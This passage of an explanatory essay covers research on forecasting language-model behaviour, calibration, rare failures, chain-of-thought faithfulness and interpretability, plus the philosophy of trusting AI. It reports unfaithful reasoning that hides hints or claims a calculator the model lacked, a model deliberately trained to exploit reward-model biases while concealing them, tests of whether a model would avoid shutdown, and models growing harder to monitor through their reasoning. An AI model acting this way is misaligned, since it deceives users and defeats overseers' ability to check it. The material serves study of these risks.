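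A teacher who knows that a pupil struggles with fractions can choose suitable exercises without knowing what mistake the pupil is making. A demand profile gives similar knowledge. It would not have revealed that the hospital's classifier responded to a stamp in the corner of its scans, unless someone had thought to write a rubric for stamps.

### Forecasts from written reasoning

Reasoning models write a long text before they answer. A user could read it to judge how well the answer is supported, but it isn't always a faithful account of how the model reached the answer. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, therefore trained a second model to make forecasts from this text, whether or not it is faithful.

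The first task was to forecast how often the model would repeat an answer if asked the same question again. The researchers asked the model each question ten times. If seven runs gave answer B, each of those seven matched six of the other nine, so the correct forecast for each was 6/9, or 0.67.

The second task was to forecast how much the answer depended on each part of the prompt. The researchers deleted one part at a time, such as a single piece of evidence, and ran the shortened prompt ten times. Suppose the original answer appeared in 90% of runs with the full prompt and in 30% without that piece of evidence. The correct forecast is the proportional drop, (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9, or about 0.67.

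The forecaster starts as a copy of the model whose behaviour it will forecast, with a small added network that produces the forecast. Training adjusts the whole copy. The repeated runs are needed only for training, after which the forecaster makes each forecast from a single run of the original model.

Levy and colleagues tested the method on two small models, OLMo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3.5-2B, with about 7 billion and 2 billion weights. The questions involved factual claims, logic puzzles and, for OLMo only, maths word problems. They also gave the same runs to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two much larger models, and asked for the same forecasts. The table gives the rank correlation between forecasts and results, where 1 means that the forecasts put every case in the right order:

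| Forecasts made by | Answer recurs (OLMo) | Depends on prompt part (OLMo) | Answer recurs (Qwen) | Depends on prompt part (Qwen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.571 | 0.731 | 0.740 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.305 | 0.672 | 0.224 | 0.417 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.308 | 0.690 | 0.267 | 0.522 |

The trained forecaster did best on every measure and used less than one ten-thousandth of the larger models' estimated compute. OLMo's judgments of its own runs had correlations no higher than 0.23.

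The results varied more within each kind of question. For factual claims, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly better than the forecaster at predicting whether OLMo would repeat its answer (0.607 against 0.580). For maths problems, the forecaster scored only 0.140.

Levy and colleagues also say that removing the written reasoning made both kinds of forecast substantially worse. Their figures support this for recurring answers, where the correlation fell from 0.568 to 0.316. For dependence on the prompt, it fell only from 0.723 to 0.714 in the closest comparison, so the prompt and the answer seem to contain most of the useful information.

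The method does poorly on unfamiliar questions. A forecaster trained on two kinds of question and tested on the third had correlations of 0.242, 0.005 and 0.118 for recurring answers. Further training on the third kind raised them to 0.539, 0.438 and 0.193. A general assistant constantly receives new kinds of request, so its forecaster would need much broader training. The best results also require access to the original model's weights, which users of most commercial assistants don't have. The method was tested on only two small models, so nobody can tell from these results how well it would work on the largest ones.

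Even a perfect forecast of this sort wouldn't show the parent whether the answer about the medicines is right. An answer that is unlikely to recur deserves suspicion, but a model may also give the same wrong answer every time, and a good forecaster would then correctly predict that it will recur.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest way to forecast whether a model will succeed is to ask the model. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. Some questions required calculation, and others were about facts that were practically impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

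Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, with 0.103. Five models did worse than random guessing, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367, mainly because it stated very high confidence in wrong answers.

Accurate models have an advantage on this score, so beating the random guesser doesn't prove much about self-knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time. If it had stated 82.7% confidence in every answer, it would have scored about 0.143. Its actual score was better, so its stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

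Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation. With more reasoning, GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort, but it was slightly worse at high effort (0.121). A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, but one person and 200 questions are too few to establish how people compare with models.

Models predict their own success less accurately on long tasks. In the programming experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, a Gemini model that had finished its work predicted 77% success on average but succeeded 22% of the time. Barkan and colleagues found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps. After failures, some models lowered their estimates and made much better decisions, but others didn't. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their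 estimates, so poor decisions came mainly from inaccurate estimates.

### How training changes confidence

A "base" model is a language model that has been trained to predict text but not yet trained further to be a useful assistant. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that base models can be well calibrated without being trained for it. They measured confidence by asking a question many times and grouping answers with the same meaning. If seven out of ten answers mean "Paris", the model's confidence in Paris is 70%.

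They argue that training should remove miscalibration because correcting it is an easy way to predict text better. Suppose a base model is 70% confident in its answers to a set of questions, but only 60% of them are right. It would predict text better if it gave those answers less probability, so training should already have pushed it to do so. This works only if the model can estimate, before it starts to write, which answer it will give. The researchers proved part of this argument and offered partial evidence for the rest.

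The condition fails when a model has to work out the answer step by step, so the theory predicts poor calibration for models that reason first. It also gives no reason to expect good calibration after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for outputs they prefer. Experiments on models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion weights supported both points. Base models were reliably calibrated only when they answered in a word or a sentence. Users can therefore rely less on calibration, since the assistants they use have normally had further training and often reason before they answer.

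A model's stated confidence can be a poor guide to whether it is right, even when the model contains better information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that assistants with 3 to 9 billion weights stated nearly the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found well-calibrated information about accuracy inside models, but it was almost unrelated to the internal signal for their stated confidence. Altering the models' internal activity so that their stated confidence matched the internal estimate of accuracy reduced the calibration error.

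Developers can also reward a model for stating accurate confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that this can be difficult because a model learns only from the figures it outputs. A model that states 95% almost every time will rarely learn that 40% would have received a higher reward. The paper proposes using training examples to change the model's habitual figures before the rewards begin.

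### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A provider also has to worry about failures that are very unlikely on any one request. If one request in a million produces a dangerous answer, a test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly miss the problem. A service handling a billion requests a day would produce about 1,000 such answers daily. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that behaviour never observed during development is likely to become prominent at this scale.

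*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) forecasts the number of failures by multiplying the measured failure rate by the expected number of requests. For example, a rate of 0.2% over a million requests gives 2,000 failures. But if the test finds no failures, this method forecasts none, however many requests are expected.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a test without failures. A request that gets a safe answer today may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one, which testers can estimate from the model's probabilities or by running the request many times. Let $Q(n)$ be the level of risk that only one request in $n$ reaches. The method assumes that, for the riskiest requests,

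$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants. The researchers estimate them from the ten riskiest requests in the test and extend the curve to larger numbers.

Suppose that one request in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing instructions for a dangerous chemical, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% chance. The second probability is the square root of the first, so its logarithm is half as large. Under the formula, every further tenfold increase in $n$ halves the logarithm again. One request in 10,000 should therefore have at least a 10% chance, and one in 100,000 at least about a 32% chance, although no request in the test came close to that.

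When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of tests of the single riskiest request, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated that risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. With a margin that wide, a forecast of 5% could mean anything from 0.5% to 50%, but it may be accurate enough for a developer to see that a problem needs attention before release.

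They also tried to forecast whether any set of instructions would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a harmful option, such as avoiding being shut down. When no instructions in the test had made the harmful option more likely than not, the worst-case forecasts were off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. These were multiple-choice questions, and a model may act differently when it has real tools.

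Jones and colleagues forecast at most a thousandfold increase in requests, and always assume that the requests come from the same population as the test. Attackers who adapt to a model's defences would break that assumption. The method may also need a very large number of runs to estimate a tiny probability. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by repeatedly shifting effort towards partly written answers that seem more likely to end in the rare failure.

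### Why scaling laws don't answer the question

Scaling laws, which often take the form of a power law, are the best-known forecasts in AI. They predict how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as developers use more computing power and data for training. This helps developers decide whether a larger model is worth its cost. But an average over a vast amount of text is little help in forecasting whether the model will correctly answer a particular question, such as one about two medicines.

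Some versions forecast test scores instead. The supplement to Zhou and colleagues' paper describes "observational scaling laws", which use results from many existing models to predict how a new model from a known family will score on a benchmark. A prediction that the score will rise from 80% to 90% doesn't identify which questions the model will still get wrong. Jones and colleagues' curve differs because it starts with the risk of individual requests and describes one model as the number of requests grows.

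### Testing the forecaster

A forecaster is a machine learning system, so a user needs grounds for trusting it too. But its task is much narrower than the assistant's. It gives a probability, which anyone can score once somebody has checked the assistant's answer.

An accounting firm could therefore test a forecaster much as a hospital tests a scan classifier, by recording its forecasts for 1,000 of the firm's recent requests and having accountants check the model's answers. The firm should assess tax and payroll questions separately, and repeat the test when the provider replaces the model. A good result on someone else's benchmark is weaker evidence, since even the assessor based on demand levels did worse on new benchmarks.

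The people who check the answers need to be independent of the model. If another language model does all the checking, the forecaster may learn to predict that model's judgments, including its mistakes. The firm also has to keep giving the assistant some of the requests it would normally withhold and checking the answers, because otherwise it can't find out whether the low forecasts were right.

Forecasts of very rare failures are harder to score. If the true risk is one in a million, forecasts of zero and one in a thousand both get nearly perfect Brier scores, even though zero means the failure is impossible and one in a thousand is a thousand times too high. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of scoring rules that can handle such small probabilities and penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

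Even with a better score, measuring rare failures takes many test cases. Showing that a failure occurs less than once in a million requests would take about three million checked requests without a failure. Most developers can't check that many before release, so they have to assume that the curve from their smaller test continues. They may discover that it doesn't only after the model is in use.

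## How well are language models understood, and can trust rest on that?

A developer who sees no dangerous answers in a test of 100,000 requests still has to guess what will happen over the next billion. Knowing how the model produces its answers might improve that guess. For example, the engineer who discovered the stamp on the hospital's scans could predict problems with a machine that nobody had tested.

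People can learn how a language model works by reading its description of its reasoning or by examining the network. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2025) reviews explanations of individual outputs and "mechanistic interpretability", the study of a model's inner workings. It defines trust as users' willingness to adopt a system and believe its conclusions. By that definition, an explanation succeeds if people find it convincing, even if it is false. Justified trust requires a faithful explanation, which describes what actually produced the output.

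### Planting a hint

Researchers call the text that reasoning models write before answering a "chain of thought". Nobody can check whether this text is faithful without knowing something that influenced the answer, so researchers supply an influence themselves:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
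3. If the answer changes to C, check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

A few answers would have changed by chance, but the hint is usually the likeliest cause.

Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

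Rates this low are a problem for anyone who reads the reasoning to catch a bad influence. Suppose a hint determines 100 of a model's 200 answers, and the reasoning mentions the hint in only 25 of those 100. Of the 175 answers whose reasoning doesn't mention the hint, 75 still depended on it, or 43%. If the reasoning mentioned the hint in 90 of the 100 answers, the figure would be 10 out of 110, or 9%.

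Young tested 12 reasoning models with public weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. The share of cases in which a model's reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so some newer models do much better than DeepSeek-R1 did, though on a different test. Across the models, the reasoning mentioned "consistency" hints 35.5% of the time and "sycophancy" hints, which invite a model to agree with somebody, 53.9% of the time. In ordinary use, people often give sycophancy hints unintentionally, for example by writing "I think it's just a cold."

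*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini on medical questions that included misleading hints. The models gave the hinted wrong answer 74% to 85% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude mentioned the hint in 51% of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. A doctor who includes a mistaken hunch in a prompt could get it back as a diagnosis, with reasoning that seems to support it independently.

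### Reasoning on ordinary questions

Models may describe their reasoning unfaithfully even without artificial, planted hints, though perhaps less often. Conmy (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models for contradictory answers to pairs of ordinary questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, with a coherent-looking argument each time. Preliminary evidence suggests that they were biased towards yes or no and that their arguments didn't mention this. The rate of these contradictions was as high as 13% for models in commercial use, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

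Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.04% is compatible with its 25% in the hint test, which counts only answers that a hint has changed. Conmy's questions contain no hint and may seldom trigger a bias. Contradictions also reveal only one kind of unfaithful reasoning. A model can answer both questions consistently even when its text doesn't describe how it reached its answers.

A model's written reasoning can be useful to read even when it is incomplete. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda suggests that a model probably can't complete a task at the limits of its ability without writing down its intermediate steps. A reader would then see at least those steps.

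This advantage may shrink. Pachocki (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, reports OpenAI's research on how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control the content of their written reasoning. Models that predicted text better before further training also reasoned better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Although both measures are imperfect, Pachocki concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. The forecasters that Levy and colleagues trained would also have less information to use if models wrote down less of their reasoning.

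### Adding 36 and 59

Researchers can study how a model works by examining its internals instead of relying on its own explanations. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. They first trained a second network to imitate the output of the model's neurons, using 30 million units called features. Each feature is active on relatively few inputs and often corresponds to something people can name, such as Texas. The researchers name a feature by reading texts on which it is active.

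For a given prompt, researchers then calculate which features raised or lowered the activity of others on the way to the output. They draw these effects as a diagram and remove the less important parts. Since the diagram describes the imitation, they have to test it on the original model. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the diagram led from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

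To add 36 and 59, the model used two routes at the same time. One estimated the size of the answer. Features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. The other found the last digit exactly. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

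When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But the diagram showed the same two routes as before. The explanation doesn't have to match the method because, as Lindsey and colleagues note, a model learns to give explanations by imitating the ones in its training data, and learns to add through a separate process.

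This false account did no harm, because the answer was right, but it could mislead a user about new cases. The school method works for numbers of any length, so a user who believed it was the model's method might expect the model to add 50-digit numbers as reliably as two-digit ones, but the two routes in the diagram don't support that expectation.

Tracing can also expose written reasoning that looks sounder than it is. Claude 3.5 Haiku can't directly compute the cosine of 23,423. When a prompt required that value, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, although it didn't have one. The diagram showed no sign of a calculation. In another version, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand, and the diagram showed the model working backwards from that answer to find an intermediate step that would lead to it.

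Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Even in those cases, it captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For example, it doesn't explain how the model selects which earlier words to use, so it can't show why the model used the user's answer. The published examples are also a biased sample, because the researchers chose cases where the method had worked.

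### Are neurons readable after all?

Lindsey and colleagues used an imitation of the model because individual neurons seemed too muddled to study. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition.

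Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, examined neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B, treating each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. By this count, roughly 90% had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and the remaining 2% to 4% were unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, published in 2023, had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its loosest measure.

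Many neurons that seem to mix concepts may have grown from one concept to a related one. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the 90% figure is rough, because it depends on how one treats weak activity and defines a single job.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions in different ways. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computation can be described about as compactly with neurons as with learned features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron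 can still have unrelated uses at different times, such as one that contributes "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, tested whether short descriptions of neurons are accurate. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is less impressive for a neuron that rarely fires. If a neuron fires in 1% of passages, and the predictions are right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't, only about one in six predictions that it will fire will be correct.

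The researchers also removed neurons and replaced their strong activity with simulations based on the descriptions. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, so the descriptions missed about a quarter of the effect even where the neurons were most active.

A model can be hard to understand as a whole even if each of its neurons is easy to describe. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Cammarata, the blogger inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token (a word or part of a word) fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models got larger. But the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so explaining one of its outputs means following many more neurons.

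Researchers can also see meaning where there is none. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photos of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis seemed to find brain activity related to the photos because it did not correct for the large number of comparisons. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that many interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, much like the heatmaps that Adebayo and colleagues tested, and recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives. The Sacramento experiment is therefore much better evidence than a convincing name for a feature.

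### Predicting new failures from a mechanism

A well-tested mechanism can help people predict failures that no test has covered. Lindsey and colleagues found that features that represent being unable to answer are active by default when Claude 3.5 Haiku is used as an assistant, and that familiar names suppress them. The model therefore named Michael Jordan's sport but said it couldn't name one for the unknown Michael Batkin. When the researchers activated the features for familiar names and known answers, the model named a seemingly random sport for Batkin.

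This suggests that a model is especially likely to invent facts about a person when it has learned the person's name but little else about them. Lindsey and colleagues found some evidence of this in a real error, in which the model recognised an author's name and made up a paper. Users can apply the finding without access to the network by checking answers about minor public figures more carefully than answers about celebrities.

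But they can't work out from the mechanism how often the model will invent something, and the mechanism is only part of the explanation. For example, activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make the model decline to name Jordan's sport.

Findings about one prompt may also not apply to others. In a simple medical case, the prompt described a pregnant patient's symptoms without naming pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication. Features for pre-eclampsia still became active, and the model suggested a further symptom to ask about. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested a symptom of a different illness, which is good evidence that the diagnosis played a part in its original suggestion. Lindsey and colleagues say this evidence doesn't justify trusting medical answers without a human expert.

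### An audit for a hidden goal

Looking inside a model could be especially useful if training has given it a goal that its answers don't reveal. Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately created such a model so that auditors could try to find the goal.

According to Lindsey and colleagues' summary, the training data included a fictional study of biases in reward models, which are programs that score a model's outputs during training. The biases included preferences for recipes with chocolate and for poems that end with a verse about the poem. Further training taught the model to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases from the study that this training had left out, so it had apparently learned a general strategy of seeking high scores from reward models.

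*The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes what appears to be the same exercise. One team put a fault into a model, and several others had to work out what was wrong. More than one succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

Because the organisers knew the answer, they could check the auditors' conclusions, which is impossible for most real faults. But the auditors knew there was something to find, and their success doesn't show that auditors need to look inside a model. A commenter on Nanda's essay notes that methods using only text, such as writing the beginning of the model's reply for it, also seemed very powerful in this research. The commenter worries that these methods would work less well on commercial models, because companies put much more effort into making them sound friendly.

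Lindsey and colleagues later studied the model themselves, already knowing its goal. A feature for the reward-model biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one when they presented the same messages without the conversation format. When they suppressed the features for these biases, the chance that the model would add a verse about its poem fell from about 48% to 12%.

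When the prompt asked for the best ingredient to put in soup, however, the model arrived at "chocolate" mainly through routes other than the bias features. Suppressing those features did change the answer to "vegetables", but an auditor who traced only them would have missed most of what pushed the model towards chocolate, even after finding its hidden goal.

Auditors may be better able to find a fault if they have a copy of the model from before it appeared. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in further-trained models with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. But the comparison can't reveal a fault that was already in the original.

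### Why finding nothing proves little

Auditors need only one confirmed finding to show that a model has a fault. To show that it has none, they need a method that would have found almost any fault. Suppose they think there is a probability $q$ that a model has a particular hidden goal, and their method would detect it with probability $d$. If the method never raises a false alarm and finds nothing, the probability that the model has the goal is

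$$\frac{q(1-d)}{q(1-d) + (1-q)}$$

If the auditors start with $q$ at 10%, the results are as follows:

| Chance that the method detects the goal if it is there | Chance that the goal is there after a search finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

When a weak method finds no faults in a model, the probability that the model has one hardly changes. Lindsey and colleagues think their own tools would very likely miss important problems. They estimate that they gain insight from about a quarter of prompts, but this isn't a detection rate for faults, so it can't simply be put into the formula.

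A positive finding is much stronger evidence if auditors can confirm it. If a method detects the goal 25% of the time and raises a false alarm on 10% of models without it, an alarm alone raises the probability that a model has the goal from 10% to only about 22%. To confirm the finding, the auditors can suppress the features they found and see whether the suspicious behaviour stops. This experiment can confirm a fault even if nobody understands most of the model, but no single experiment can rule out every other fault.

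Auditors can estimate a detection rate by planting faults, as Marks and colleagues did, but faults that arise naturally may be harder to find. There is no obvious way to estimate the rate for kinds of fault nobody has thought of.

A weak method can still be worth adding to others. Suppose behavioural tests and interpretability would each detect half of hidden goals, and their misses are independent. Together they would detect 75%. If the probability that a model has a hidden goal starts at 10%, it falls to 2.7% when neither method finds anything, about half what it would be with one method alone. But if both methods miss the same goals, the second adds nothing.

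### Amodei and Nanda

Amodei thinks interpretability could eventually provide an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably identify a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive. Amodei argues that behaviour is an especially poor guide to deception, because a deceptive system would also try to look honest. Soon after Lindsey and colleagues published their results, Amodei bet that such a scan would be possible within 5 to 10 years, and set Anthropic the goal of developing interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

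Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but now thinks that this view faults behavioural tests for falling short of a standard that interpretability can't meet either. Interpretability tools miss things, and nobody has a complete account of a model against which to check an explanation. A sufficiently capable system might also learn to organise its computations so that the tools can't read them. Nanda tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe and, without major breakthroughs, doesn't expect any current approach to achieve this for systems far more capable than people. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports the view that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

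One commenter suggests a way around having to rule out hidden faults. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could build a system from only that part and run it instead. They wouldn't have to prove that the other 0.1% was harmless, because they would have left it out. Tigges and colleagues took a small step in this direction. They removed the weakest 92.2% of a model's neuron activity, which raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. But they chose what to keep by its strength, not by whether anyone understood it.

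Another commenter answered that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of models that researchers had tried to explain. A further reply warned that a system built from "understood" features might still carry over things nobody had noticed, for example in the exact strength of each feature. Many simple rules that make sense individually could also behave unexpectedly together.

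The neuron studies of late 2026 give Amodei some support. Nanda's doubts rested partly on superposition, which would spread important concepts across many neurons in ways that are hard to detect. If Cammarata is right, that obstacle is smaller than it seemed. But Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons had recognisable connections with the fact. Showing that a model has no hidden goal remains difficult.

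Amodei and Nanda disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest. Amodei says that even partial progress in interpretability helps to find more problems. Nanda also supports further work on it, as one imperfect safeguard among several. A tool that detects most problems would meet Anthropic's goal but still fall far short of a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe.

It would also be hard to prove that a tool detects most problems, because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Someone choosing an assistant today could reasonably count a clean internal audit slightly in its favour, and give it more weight if the auditors had found faults that others had planted in similar models.

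## Does trusting a language model also require that its aims be right?

Auditors look for hidden goals because a capable model could use its abilities for something its users don't want. People have the same worry about each other. A patient wants a doctor who knows medicine and puts the patient's health first. Whether a language model must also have the right aims to be trusted depends on what trust is and on how much the model decides for itself.

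### Reliance and the extra factor

*Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys the philosophical debate about trust. The standard view is that trust is reliance plus an "extra factor", but philosophers disagree about what the factor is. Karen Jones thinks it is the expectation that the other person will be favourably moved by the fact that someone is counting on them. Katherine Hawley thinks it is the other person's commitment. For example, a friend might keep a secret because she cares about the person who told her, or because she has taken on an obligation to keep it. If she keeps it only to avoid trouble, that person can rely on her silence without trusting her in Jones's sense.

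The usual evidence that trust involves more than reliance is that a friend who reveals a secret betrays someone, but a broken alarm clock does not. On the rival rational choice account, people trust someone when they calculate that the person is likely enough to do what they want, whatever the person's motives. Critics object that this describes only reliance, because it can't explain why a breach of trust deserves blame.

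### Can anyone trust an AI system?

The answers look different for a scan classifier and for an agent that chooses its own steps. Suppose a small firm gives an agent access to its cloud account and asks it to cut the computing bill. The agent could cancel idle servers, move files to cheaper storage or delete the backups, and the firm hasn't told it which to do.

Ryan argues that people can rely on AI but can't trust it, because it has no motives and can't bear responsibility, and would replace the phrase "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?*, by Stamatiou and Karakonstantis, reaches a similar conclusion about voice assistants. Ryan's position suits the classifier, because the hospital needs to know how often the labels are right and loses nothing by avoiding the word "trust". The firm can avoid the word too, but it still needs to know whether the agent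 will delete the backups. Ryan's argument is about what to call the firm's expectations of the agent, and doesn't help the firm decide whether to hold them.

According to Sutrop, people who say they trust AI really trust the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. This view assigns blame correctly, since the hospital could reasonably feel betrayed by a developer that knew its classifier responded to a stamp on the scans and kept quiet. However, a developer's good intentions are weaker evidence about the agent. Durán and Pozzi point out that developers can't always foresee the behaviour of systems that learn and adapt, so honest people may build an agent that deletes backups.

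Sutrop's view also covers the people who deploy a system, whose aims can matter even when a classifier is accurate. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a certified system that estimates a person's risk of future illness. If a health insurer uses it to set premiums, the customer has good reason for distrust, because the insurer earns more when the estimates are too high.

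Nickel holds that trusting an AI system means granting it discretion, which is a limited authority to settle a question. A doctor might let a system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery, expecting it to work as it ought to. The developers are obliged to make sure that it does, and the doctor trusts them "through the AI application". Durán and Pozzi object that this leaves unclear whether the doctor trusts the system or only its makers. Still, Nickel's account captures the main difference between the two examples. The hospital lets the classifier choose one of four labels, while the firm lets its agent choose among more actions than anyone could list.

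Ferrario and colleagues describe a minimal form of trust as reliance without monitoring. A doctor who checks a system's recommendations is only relying on it, and starts to trust it when they stop checking. *Caveat usor* (2023) similarly treats one form of trust as an attitude of no longer questioning whether something is doing its job. Durán and Pozzi doubt that this differs from reliance, since people rely on many things they never check. The account also doesn't cover when people should trust a system. By this standard, a hospital that has radiologists re-read 50 scans a week doesn't fully trust its classifier, although it has better grounds for confidence than a hospital that checks nothing. Monitoring matters more for the agent, which could delete the backups between two checks.

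Others argue that AI systems have a minimal kind of agency of their own. Starke and colleagues compare them to the Berlin key, which a person can't remove from the lock without locking the door. The key helps get people to lock up, so in a weak sense it acts. But a key can only carry out its designer's purpose, and the firm's difficulty is that its agent might do something no designer intended.

### Competence and alignment

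Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, turn the extra factor into a practical requirement. A user's trust in an assistant is justified, they argue, only if there is good evidence of competence and of alignment, meaning that the assistant fits the user's values and interests. They apply both conditions to the developer as well, so trust can fail in four ways:

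| | Lack of competence | Lack of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It manages a user's savings badly, and the user knows too little about finance to notice | It takes steps that depart from what the user wanted |
| Developer | It can't give technical assurance that the assistant is safe | It designs the assistant to favour hotels that have paid for the privilege |

All six authors worked at Google, which sells such assistants, but they hold developers to a fairly demanding standard. Their account also goes further than Lee and See's "purpose", which concerns why designers built a machine, because an assistant can be misaligned even if its designers meant well.

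The two conditions can be hard to separate. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that was trained on forum posts by non-experts and gives convincing but unsafe advice. They treat this as a failure of alignment, but one could equally say that the assistant doesn't know enough medicine.

None of this requires an assistant to have feelings or intentions. Manzini and colleagues use "agency" to mean the ability to carry out a long series of actions towards a user's goal without instructions for each one. The user of such a system has to form expectations about steps that nobody has specified, and a competent system could take the wrong steps very efficiently.

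### Why discretion makes the difference

If a classifier somehow had a bad aim, it could pursue that aim only by giving wrong labels, which a fair test would count as errors. But an agent may finish its task and still do harm along the way, sometimes through actions that were not possible in any test. Its record of good behaviour therefore helps predict its behaviour in new conditions only if the same tendencies guide it there.

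Suppose the firm's agent either respects limits ($G$) or crosses them whenever that saves money ($B$). The firm wants to know which, and has a record of clean tests, $R$. By Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability,

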